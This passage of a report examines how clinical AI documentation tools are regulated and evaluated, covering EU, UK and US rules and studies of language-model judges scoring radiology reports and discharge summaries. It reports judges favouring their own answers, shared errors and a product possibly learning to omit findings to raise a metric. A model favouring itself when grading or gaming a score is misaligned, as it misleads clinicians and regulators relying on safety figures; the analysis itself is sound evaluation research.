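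Clinical performance concerns what happens when the intended users work with the software. MDCG wants testing to cover the intended patients, the conditions of use and every group of users. Here that means ward doctors editing drafts at the end of a shift and family doctors reading the result. A judge that grades raw drafts doesn't measure how either group uses the software. The manufacturer could also run the judge on the signed summaries, which would give some idea of how many errors remain after editing. But finding out whether family doctors notice the warfarin instruction requires testing them.

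None of this necessarily involves patient outcomes. MDCG recognises that the benefit of software may lie in providing accurate information, while the final result depends on later care. In its example of software that detects organs on CT scans, the literature, technical results and usability testing are enough together. A notified body that treated the discharge-summary tool in the same way would rely heavily on technical performance, and therefore on the judge.

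However, MDCG also says that a prospective study may be necessary when the output affects decisions about a patient's management, as a discharge summary does. This seems a better precedent for summaries than the organ-outlining software, because a radiologist can compare the outlines with the scan, whereas a family doctor usually can't check a summary against the full hospital record.

Article 61(10) of the MDR lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical testing alone if it can justify this from its risk analysis. A company might try to use this route to submit little more than a benchmark result. That would be hard to justify for a discharge-summary tool, since hospitals have plenty of real admissions to test it on. Even under Article 61(10), the manufacturer would have to write a clinical evaluation.

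Automated scores may be most valuable when the product changes. MDCG expects manufacturers to consider revalidating clinical performance with each new release, and to record their reasons if they decide not to. A tool built on another company's language model might need revalidating several times a year, and few manufacturers could assemble a panel of clinicians each time.

### What the AI Act adds

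The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices that a third party, such as a notified body, must assess. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow category of self-certified devices may fall outside the high-risk class.

Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require the manufacturer to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, the manufacturer must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. Article 72 requires a post-market monitoring plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the product's life, which the manufacturer can build into the surveillance that the Medical Device Regulation already requires.

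The instructions for the discharge-summary tool might state that at least 95% of drafts contain no serious error. The company would have to set that threshold before testing, as it would under the FDA's proposals. But the Act lets the company choose the metric, and "accuracy" can mean several things for written text, as Kornblith's work on emergency summaries showed. A hospital comparing two products could receive two correct figures that measure different things. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually help.

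These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, passed the European Parliament on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. A discharge-summary tool released in 2027 could therefore avoid them at first, though perhaps not for long if its maker keeps replacing the underlying model.

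The amendments nearly removed medical devices from most of these rules. Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the MDR alone, and that Parliament proposed moving devices to Annex I, Section B of the Act, where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The final text did this for machinery, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but left medical devices under both laws. The industry's complaint about duplication is partly fair, since both laws require monitoring after release. But the AI Act's duty to tell users a system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it is more explicit than anything in MDCG's guidance, and hospitals would have lost this useful protection if devices had been moved.

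### Britain and the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Approved Bodies, the British equivalent of notified bodies, assess riskier devices, while manufacturers certify most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk group, themselves. Documentation tools that would need outside review in the EU can be Class I in Britain or fall outside device regulation. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports new MHRA guidance that some voice tools are not devices if they only transcribe, summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

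Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a "sandbox" in which it works with manufacturers to try out ways to test real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a project that used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports for Philips, then assessed their quality with both software and human reviewers. The MHRA's main worry was that a model judging another model's output may reinforce the other's errors and biases instead of checking them independently, a problem it called "circularity". It called for more research on using AI to validate AI.

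The pilot also tested SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica product that bases its answers on passages from official clinical guidelines. It gave no hallucinated answers to 436 medical questions, while a baseline model gave 23. This is good evidence that looking up trusted sources helps, but SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could still be up to about 0.7%. The MHRA similarly warns that hallucinations may be too rare to show up before release.

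The next round ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. One was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool very similar to the discharge-summary tool in this report. It drafts a structured summary from a patient's hospital notes, and a clinician accepts or edits the draft or writes a new one. NHS England's account appears in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which does not represent MHRA policy.

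The team used a language model, Claude 3.7, to score summaries on groundedness (the share of sentences with direct support in the notes), completeness, conciseness, readability and toxicity. The summariser initially used Claude 3.7 too, so the model was grading its own writing.

When the team replaced the summariser with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, completeness and conciseness improved but readability fell. The judge's explanations suggested that the new model was including more information. The team had told the judge to assume a non-clinical reader, but the tool's primary users are clinicians and administrators, so the lower readability score may not mean that the summaries were worse for doctors. The score detected a real change, but a person had to work out whether it mattered.

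The team then ran the same set of notes through the summariser and the judge 500 times. Groundedness stayed at 1.0, but completeness varied widely. The variation could come from the summaries, the judge or both, and in any case it would make a small decline hard to spot from a few scores. NHS England concluded that its completeness measure was probably inadequate. As an alternative, it had clinicians write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and BERTScore compares the answers. This brings clinicians' priorities into the test, though two answers that differ only in a drug dose may still be scored as similar.

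In another experiment, the team introduced a new disease halfway through a four-week set of synthetic notes, and the scores stayed steady. NHS England suggests that the summariser may have inferred what the disease was from the surrounding text, so its summaries could have been fine and the scores correct. Alternatively, the summariser and the judge may both have lacked knowledge of the disease, and the summaries could have been wrong without the scores falling. This second possibility is the circularity problem that the MHRA identified in the pilot. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes.

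All of this testing used synthetic data, and the team had not calibrated the judge or measured the severity of errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully built judge would work. They better illustrate the evidence a manufacturer might have when it certifies a product, since NHS England intends to self-certify the tool as Class I, without an Approved Body checking the judge.

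The project's main purpose was to test a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance the updates a manufacturer may make without a new review. The draft UK rules on such plans do not cover Class I devices.

The MHRA concludes in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that a language-model judge is "insufficient as a sole assurance mechanism". It says automated metrics can support monitoring but cannot replace calibration by clinicians. This is a clearer position than the FDA has taken, but it comes from a sandbox report, not formal guidance, and rests mainly on the Safe Summarisation project.

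The Airlock also showed how much a score can depend on the test conditions. TORTUS, a company whose software writes notes from recorded consultations, tested two safeguards on simulated data and then in shadow deployment in real clinics. A filter for invented content cut the share of text that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulation, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in the clinics. A guardrail against manipulative instructions did well in simulation but had no significant effect in the clinics, because real users rarely try to manipulate the software. A benchmark full of such attacks would have greatly overstated the guardrail's usefulness.

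The MHRA also warns that clinicians may check drafts less carefully as they come to trust a tool, so manufacturers should monitor human review as well as the software. British law already requires manufacturers, including those that certify their own devices, to monitor products after release. But the MHRA says it is still unclear which aspects of an AI system's behaviour they should monitor, how often, and what counts as a meaningful change.

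### The National Commission

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in 2025, reported on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission recommends staged authorisation, in which new models would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they proved safe. It also wants continuous monitoring, public information on the safety of individual devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

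HTN reports that the Commission is concerned about how little is known about the risks and benefits of self-declared Class I products, and thinks some may need more oversight before release. For a tool like Safe Summarisation, that oversight would matter more than any change to the metrics, because someone outside the company would finally review them. Staged authorisation should also reduce reliance on premarket scores. But continuous monitoring would be expensive without automated scores, and the headline recommendations include no standard for the software that produces those scores.

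The recommendations have no legal force. The government promised a cross-government response when they were published, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### Comparison with the United States

In the United States, the FDA itself decides on most devices that need review. In the EU and Britain, the manufacturer chooses and pays a reviewer, called a notified body in the EU and an Approved Body in Britain, so two companies could get different decisions about the same automated judge. That might get good methods accepted sooner than a single cautious agency would, but it could also encourage companies to seek out a lenient reviewer.

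Neither MDCG's guidance nor the AI Act mentions language models as evaluators. The FDA's discussion paper discusses using one as an adjudicator, and the MHRA says that a language model's verdicts are not enough on their own. A company could try to satisfy both agencies by having clinicians check a sample of an independent judge's verdicts, but neither agency says how large the sample should be or what share of serious errors the judge must catch. Under the FDA paper, the judge would be expected to be independent of the developer of the underlying model. Claude 3.7 was not independent in this way when it graded its own summaries for NHS England. No binding rule in the EU, Britain or the United States specifically prohibits a model from grading its own output.

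## How closely do automated scores match clinicians' judgements?

The best automated evaluators rank medical texts by quality in roughly the same order as clinicians do, and on some tests they agree with clinicians almost as closely as clinicians agree with one another. They are less reliable at judging individual documents, detecting missing information, and scoring kinds of text that their developers did not use. Clinicians also disagree with each other quite often, which limits what a comparison with them can prove.

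Much of the detailed evidence comes from radiology, because different teams can test their evaluators on the same patients. They use a public database, MIMIC-CXR, which contains about 377,000 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. Most of these evaluators compare a candidate report with the one a radiologist wrote at the time, which they treat as correct, and don't use the X-ray itself.

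### Chest X-ray reports

The usual test is ReXVal, released in 2023. Researchers took 50 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR and matched each with four candidate reports. The candidates were real reports on other patients, not AI output, chosen because they scored highly on one of four automatic metrics. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates, sorted the errors into six types, such as a missed finding or a wrong location, and marked each error as clinically significant or not.

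Teams usually use Kendall's tau to compare an evaluator's scores with the radiologists' error counts. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.6 means the scores and error counts agree on which report is better in 80% of pairs, while a tau of 0 means they agree in 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

*GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a tau of 0.35 for BLEU and 0.49 for BERTScore. RadCliQ, which combines several older metrics to predict the radiologists' error count, reached 0.61.

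GREEN is a language model that lists the differences between two reports, using the radiologists' six types of error. Its score is the number of matching findings divided by the sum of matching findings and significant errors, so a report with four correct findings and one significant error scores 0.8. This score had a tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error count, barely better than RadCliQ. The total number of errors GREEN listed did much better, with a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists themselves.

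Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) got a similar result from GPT-4 in *LLM-RadJudge*. It reached 0.73 when they told it to list the differences before counting them, and 0.69 when it did both in one step. With the two-step prompt, GPT-4 was about as close to the group of radiologists as the least typical radiologist in the group was.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a very crude method also does well on ReXVal. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found that report length alone has a tau of 0.55 with the radiologists' error count, about the same as BERTScore, presumably because longer reports have more room for mistakes. They therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray. BLEU then ranked 45.1% of pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. GREEN ranked 73.9% correctly, which is useful but still means it puts the worse report first about a quarter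 of the time.

Most of these metrics also count a missed collapsed lung and a missed minor change as one error each. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, tried to fix this with a judge that weights each abnormal finding. Urgent findings count 1, non-urgent findings that change care count 0.5, findings with little effect count 0.25, and harmless or expected findings count 0. The weights depend on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts 0 in a 75-year-old but may matter in a 25-year-old.

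CRIMSON's score had a tau of 0.61 to 0.71 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors on ReXVal, depending on which set of candidates it ranked. GREEN's tau was 0.62 to 0.70, so CRIMSON's weighting made little difference to this result. The difference was much larger on 30 difficult cases that CRIMSON's developers wrote and three cardiothoracic radiologists reviewed. CRIMSON ordered the reports correctly in all 30 cases and GREEN in 10. But several of those cases test what CRIMSON was designed to do, such as taking the patient's age into account, so its perfect score is weak evidence.

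### Other scans and other test sets

A better check is whether a metric still works when someone else tests it on different data. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) ran four existing metrics on two sets that radiologists had marked, in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*. RadEval has 148 chest X-rays with three candidate reports each, and the radiologists counted errors. For RaTE-Eval, which has 444 test pairs from nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body, they gave each candidate an overall mark from 0 to 5.

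All the scores fell. Across three language models, GREEN's tau was 0.29 to 0.33 on RadEval and 0.34 to 0.43 on RaTE-Eval, while CRIMSON's was 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.22 to 0.30. Two caveats apply to CRIMSON's result. Its makers built it for chest X-rays and ran it on GPT-5.2, which Bologna and colleagues did not use. Bologna and colleagues were also proposing a metric of their own, VERT, which simply asks the model for an overall accuracy score. VERT did slightly better than GREEN on both sets, at 0.33 to 0.37 and 0.43 to 0.45. (Tau tends to look low beside other statistics. Bologna and colleagues note that a tau of 0.5 can correspond to about 0.7 on the more familiar correlation scales.)

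The result also depended on what the radiologists were asked to do. Counting the errors found with GREEN's prompt gave the best tau on RadEval, at 0.51 to 0.56, where the radiologists had also counted errors. On RaTE-Eval, where they had given an overall mark, the same method's tau was only 0.19 to 0.25. A company could truthfully describe this method as the best or the worst of the group, depending on which test set it chose.

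Agreement also varied by type of scan. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VERT's tau was 0.56 on CT scans, 0.53 on X-rays, 0.46 on MRI and 0.36 on CT angiograms, which show blood vessels. Each group had only 36 to 84 pairs, so the exact order might change with a larger sample. Until recently, nobody could properly check an evaluator's error counts for body CT. According to *RadMatch* (2026), earlier public CT benchmarks rated only whole reports, although CT reports are longer and contain more measurements and incidental findings than chest X-ray reports.

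Training a judge on local data improves its agreement with clinicians only on that kind of data. Bologna and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on about 1,500 marked reports from RaTE-Eval. It reached a tau of 0.58 on that collection's test set, the highest in the study, but only 0.19 on RadEval. A hospital that buys a judge tuned on another hospital's documents should expect to validate it again.

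Newer or more expensive models are not reliably better judges either. With GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval, GPT-5 scored 0.33 when set to reason briefly, while the older and cheaper GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.42. Claude Opus's score fell from 0.45 to 0.20 when it was set to reason at length.

Omissions were the clearest weakness. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one, two or three errors into correct reports, then checked whether judges found the right number. The judges caught most of the invented findings, but when reports lacked more than one finding, every judge undercounted the omissions. This matters for the discharge-summary tool in the earlier example, because a missing follow-up appointment or test result is among the most dangerous errors in a summary.

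ReXVal and several of the newer test sets draw on the same database of English-language reports, MIMIC-CXR, so they don't measure how an automated judge would perform on reports in German or Hindi. Good results on chest X-rays are also weak evidence of how it would perform in pathology or psychiatry.

### When the radiologist's report is wrong

An evaluator that compares an AI report with a radiologist's will mark the AI report down for a correct finding that the radiologist missed. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested how much this matters. They had Google's MedGemma model write ten reports for each of 97 X-ray studies. Two board-certified radiologists then judged all 970 reports against the images, recording whether each of 12 categories, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid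 around the lung), was relevant to the patient and whether the report got it right. A report passed if it made no mistakes in the relevant categories.

Only 39.4% of the AI reports passed, but when the radiologists applied the same rules to the original human reports, 30 of those 97 failed too. In this set, most metrics therefore scored AI reports on their similarity to human reports, nearly a third of which were unacceptable.

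GREEN performed best of the 14 metric variants, with a correlation of 0.70 (Spearman's rho, a rank measure that usually gives higher values than tau). BERTScore reached 0.47 and BLEU 0.27. CheXbert, which checks whether two reports mention the same conditions from a fixed list, had a correlation of −0.13, not significantly different from zero. Kontogeorgis and colleagues point out that other researchers had used CheXbert to define an acceptable report in methods that offer statistical guarantees of quality, though such guarantees are only as reliable as the metric they use.

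One way to avoid the problem is to do without the radiologist's report. RadRef, the metric that Schwartz and colleagues built, uses an image model to estimate how likely each of 69 findings is on the X-ray, then checks whether the AI report agrees. It can therefore score a draft before any radiologist has reported on the scan. On ReXVal it ranked 73.1% of same-image pairs correctly, almost the same as GREEN, but that figure excludes the more than a third of pairs that it scored as ties. However, this method makes one AI's reading of the X-ray the standard for another's, which is close to the circularity that the MHRA warned about.

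### Harmless rewording and dangerous errors

Clinicians ignore many differences between two reports, because radiologists phrase the same finding in different ways. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated evaluators can do the same, using ReEvalMed, a benchmark of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports with clinician-defined labels. In half the pairs, the second report contains an error that could change the patient's care, such as "malignant" in place of "benign", while in the other half the differences are harmless.

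| Evaluator | Significant errors flagged | Harmless differences cleared |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19% | 19% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1, one step | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1, two steps | 95% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one step | 91.5% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two steps | 98% | 51% |
| Hulu-Med-32B, one step | 100% | 23% |

BLEU did far worse than guessing, as the earlier warfarin example would suggest. BLEU, GREEN and CRIMSON each give a number, not a pass or fail, so Lu and colleagues had to choose a pass mark for each. They picked the one that gave the best balance on the test data, which favours the metrics. Even so, GREEN was close to chance, although it had agreed well with radiologists' error counts.

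Most of the language-model judges had the opposite problem, catching nearly every significant error but also flagging a large share of the harmless differences. When Lu and colleagues had the models find the differences first and then rate their seriousness, GPT-5.1 became more balanced and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less so. Newer models have since replaced both, but the prompt will probably still matter, and its effect is hard to predict without testing.

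A score that correlates with clinicians' ratings can therefore still mostly measure style. Making a product's output sound more like the reference reports may raise its score without changing how safe it is.

### Hospital notes and summaries

Automated evaluators of hospital summaries have agreed with clinicians more closely than most of the radiology metrics have, but on narrower tasks. VeriFact checks sentences against the patient's record, and the Stanford jury looks for a few key facts. Both tasks are easier than deciding whether a summary is safe to send.

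VeriFact's 93% agreement with clinicians on AI-written summaries is measured per sentence, but a doctor signs the whole document. If a summary has 20 sentences and the software's mistakes are independent, it will agree with clinicians about every sentence in only 23% of summaries. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder summaries, which would make the true figure higher. But readers could easily take "93% agreement" to mean that the software gets 93 summaries in 100 right.

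A chatbot's advice to a patient is even harder to check, because there is often no record to compare it with and a good answer may be to ask the patient the right question.

### Average scores and single documents

Automated scores can agree with clinicians' judgements across a whole test set while disagreeing on many individual documents. GREEN's total error count had a tau of 0.79 with the radiologists', but its count of significant missed findings matched the average radiologist's in only 38% of reports. Overcounting one type of error can offset undercounting another in the total.

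Ostmeier and colleagues also had two radiologists choose the better of two AI reports for each of 100 X-rays. The team excluded cases where the radiologists disagreed, which should have left the easier ones. GREEN's scores matched the radiologists' choice 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%), which is statistically compatible with guessing. When asked directly which report was better, GPT-4 matched their choice only 23% of the time.

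The correlation of 0.70 that Kontogeorgis and colleagues found for GREEN is also based on averages. They averaged the scores of the ten AI reports on each X-ray, then compared those averages with the share of the ten that radiologists had passed. This shows that GREEN can identify the X-rays on which the AI does worse, but not that it can identify which of the ten reports on an X-ray are bad. The average may be good enough for a regulator who wants to know a product's overall pass rate, but not for a hospital that wants to stop unsafe drafts before a doctor reads them.

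Agreement figures also depend on how much the reports in the test set vary in quality. Terrible reports are easy to tell from good ones, so a set with many bad reports produces high correlations. More than 60% of the AI reports in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues failed, and half the pairs in ReEvalMed contain a significant error by design. A product that is nearly ready for sale should have far fewer serious errors, so an evaluator's agreement with clinicians on a set like ReEvalMed is weak evidence that it would detect one dangerous draft in 200.

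Two metrics that agree with radiologists about equally well can also score unusual reports very differently. Schwartz and colleagues wrote a report that mentioned no findings and compared its scores with those of MAIRA-2, a public report generator. The empty report scored higher on 1% to 90.7% of the X-rays, depending on the metric, and this variation did not reflect how well the metrics agreed with radiologists on ReXVal. If a company trained its product to maximise a metric that often scored the empty report higher, the product might learn to leave findings out.

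### How much clinicians agree with each other

Researchers usually judge an evaluator by comparing its agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another, but the latter can vary widely even within one paper. Ostmeier and colleagues report a tau between experts on ReXVal of 0.81 in one place and a range of 0.48 to 0.64 in another. This is probably because the higher figure compares each radiologist with the group, whose average smooths out individual habits, while the lower ones compare radiologists in pairs. GREEN's 0.63 looks mediocre against 0.81 but excellent against the pairwise range.

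How well radiologists agree with each other also depends heavily on the task. *RadCLARE* tested software that looks for errors in the wording of radiology reports, and two radiologists who checked 1,000 finalised reports had a good kappa of 0.77. Schwartz and colleagues gave two radiologists the harder task of finding omissions and false findings in 200 reports by looking at the X-rays. For omissions, their rankings of reports on the same image had a tau of only 0.39 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.55).

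When radiologists disagree this much, whether a metric passes can depend on which radiologist it is compared with. Schwartz and colleagues compared ten metrics with each of two radiologists separately on the omissions in 100 AI reports. Eight metrics did significantly better than chance against one radiologist, and none did against the other.

Disagreement between clinicians also limits how closely any evaluator can match them. Suppose each doctor gives the right verdict on 85% of reports, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two doctors will agree on about 75% of reports (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Software that was always right would agree with either doctor only 85% of the time, so a validation study against one doctor would report a 15% error rate for it. A panel makes a better reference standard, because the majority of three such doctors would be right about 94% of the time.

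For the same reason, it is a modest achievement for software to agree with clinicians as often as they agree with each other. In this example, software that agreed with a doctor 75% of the time would be as accurate as another doctor, and so wrong on 15% of reports. Few hospitals, however reassuring they found "as good as a clinician", would let one clinician's quick reading decide whether a product is safe.

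Software can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other. When ranking AI reports by false findings, CRIMSON agreed with each of the two radiologists about 76% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with each other 71% or 58% of the time, depending on which of them served as the standard. Part of the difference comes from the method, which gave only half credit for ties. The radiologists' counts were small whole numbers that often tied, while continuous scores rarely do.

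Shared habits could have a similar effect. If radiologists and software both tend to overlook the same faint shadow, they will agree more often without being any more accurate. Garcia and colleagues recommend that anyone setting a reference standard allow for variation between readers, and consider how many experts to recruit and how expert they need to be. Adding readers can correct individual slips, but not a mistake that the whole profession makes.

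### The case for using imperfect evaluators

Supporters of automated scores can fairly reply that clinicians are inconsistent too, and that nobody will pay them to read every output. Developers often don't use clinicians to evaluate their models. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, found that only 4 of 14 report-writing models had been through any human evaluation, typically by two to four radiologists. Bologna and colleagues trained a judge that scored 444 reports in 36 seconds. If the realistic alternative to an automated score is no check, a judge with a tau of 0.5 is a clear improvement.

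Scoring every output also helps find rare errors. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 AI summaries a year and 1% contain a serious error. A doctor who reads a random 100 of them would find one such error on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. An automated judge that catches three quarters of serious errors would flag about 75 of the 100 in the full set, though someone would still have to sort them from its false alarms. *RadCLARE* offers some support from practice, since its software found 437 of the 506 errors that the two radiologists identified in the finalised reports.

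However, this argument works better for some uses than others. When several doctors review a sample, their individual mistakes partly cancel out. A single automated judge makes the same kinds of mistake across all 10,000 summaries, and scoring more summaries will not reveal them. If the judge undercounts omissions, as those tested by Bologna and colleagues did, its estimate of the error rate will be precise but too low.

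It makes sense to pair automated metrics with expert judgement. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest using the metrics for large-scale screening and for spotting broad changes in quality, and using a smaller set of cases that experts have judged against the images to check whether each metric still tracks what clinicians care about. Those cases would have to come from the same kind of document, scan and hospital as the product's real work, since agreement fell sharply when Bologna and colleagues moved a judge from one collection of reports to another.

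## How do automated evaluators err, and how far does that distort a safety figure?

Automated evaluators make systematic errors. Language-model judges often prefer long answers and answers like their own, they miss omissions, and their scores can change when a vendor updates the underlying model. How far this distorts a safety figure depends mostly on how rare serious errors are. If 1% of discharge summaries contain a serious error, and a judge catches all of those but also flags 3% of the good summaries, the measured error rate will be almost 4%, and most of the flags will be false alarms.

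### Length, order and self-preference

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without naming the models that wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked the same answer. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

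The judges' preference for their own answers was about as strong with a rubric as without one. It was slightly weaker when they were told which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. The judges may be responding to style, or to content they would have chosen. *The Unreliable Judges* compared six models with 71 human experts as graders of free text. It also found strong self-preference among the models, although neither group could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a response.

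Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that general experimental confounds can look like self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' design rules out the simplest one, that a model's own answers are better. But a model that treats a drug as the right choice will recommend it when writing an answer and approve it when judging one, which is more like consistency than favouritism. If the drug is wrong, it passes either way, so the distinction hardly matters for a safety figure.

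Models favoured their own answers much less consistently in marks out of 5 than in rankings, which matter more to a hospital choosing between products than to a regulator reading a pass rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than outside judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, yet still ranked them above 94% of their competitors. Some of this difference probably reflects how strictly each model marks in general. A judge from the product's own model family will not necessarily inflate its pass rate, so a manufacturer would have to measure the effect.

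Longer answers also scored better. When the same judge marked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher and a mark 0.59 points higher. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete. The team has not finished the blinded physician review that would help show how much. But Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

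Other studies disagree about how common length bias is. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most models preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of its judges when they all used the same comparison prompt. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that process images as well as text, as a radiology evaluator might, and found that padding an answer swayed them more than changing the order did.

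The order of answers can distort a buyer's head-to-head test, but it doesn't affect a judge that reads one draft at a time. Repeating the test won't reveal this bias. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use that gave nearly identical results on a second run (a reliability above 0.95) but still had a severe position bias. Randomising the order, as Ansari and colleagues did, at least stops the bias from consistently favouring one product.

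### Mistakes that the judge and the product share

An automated judge can miss an error because it would make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct.

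Using another company's model as the judge may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate. The difference between leading and open-weight judges was less clear on a second dataset.

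Neither study used clinical documents, but there is some clinical evidence of the same problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of paediatric decision support in which the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Panels of several models came no closer to the physicians than the best single judge.

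Errors that a judge shares with the tool it evaluates make the judge's measured sensitivity too high. Suppose clinicians plant errors in test summaries and the judge catches 80% of them. If the judge and the discharge-summary tool misread the same abbreviations, the judge might catch only half of the errors the tool itself makes. Testing the judge on planted errors, or on another product's errors, would not reveal this gap.

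### Missing information

The difficulty with omissions that Bologna and colleagues found in radiology also appears in visit notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each an intact note and a flawed copy. They removed a fact established in the consultation, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

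One study tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model, and measured how often each judge scored a flawed copy of a note below the intact original. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Results were worse when the judges had no intact note to compare with, as in everyday use. The best of the designs that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

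Rewording the prompt, asking the judge eight times and using software to search for a better prompt did little to help it catch omissions. A missing fact leaves no text for the judge to flag, so the team had software list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt that told the model to do the same thing, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

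Other judges might do better. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, and a Gemini model using one of the same prompts flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions at a low rate of false alarms. But Fox and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since they work at Composo, whose own production judge was among those that failed.

Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If omissions are 60% of the serious errors, and a judge catches 25% of those omissions and 90% of the other serious errors, its overall sensitivity is 51%. A manufacturer that tested the judge only on invented or altered facts would report 90% sensitivity.

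*OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that learns from clinicians' past hospital summaries to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would have included. It then checks whether the AI summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed its findings on 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The average was 3.3 for a pipeline that used a language model throughout, so that pipeline found at most about 60% of the meaningful omissions.

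### When the judge changes

Developers of automated judges rarely control the underlying model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three open models with their successors and had each version score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was somewhat more lenient than the old one, and the direction of the change in Google's Gemma was unclear. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different from before.

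The Mistral model still wrote sensible, specific comments on each proposal, so someone who only skimmed its explanations could easily have missed the failure. It also still worked properly on computer code, so a vendor's general test results are weak evidence of whether an update is safe for discharge summaries. Zhang and Yang propose running both versions on about 200 stored test calls before relying on the new one, a check small enough that there is little excuse for skipping it.

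The prompt can affect an automated judge's results even more than the model does. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing products in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

### Leaked test cases and products tuned to the score

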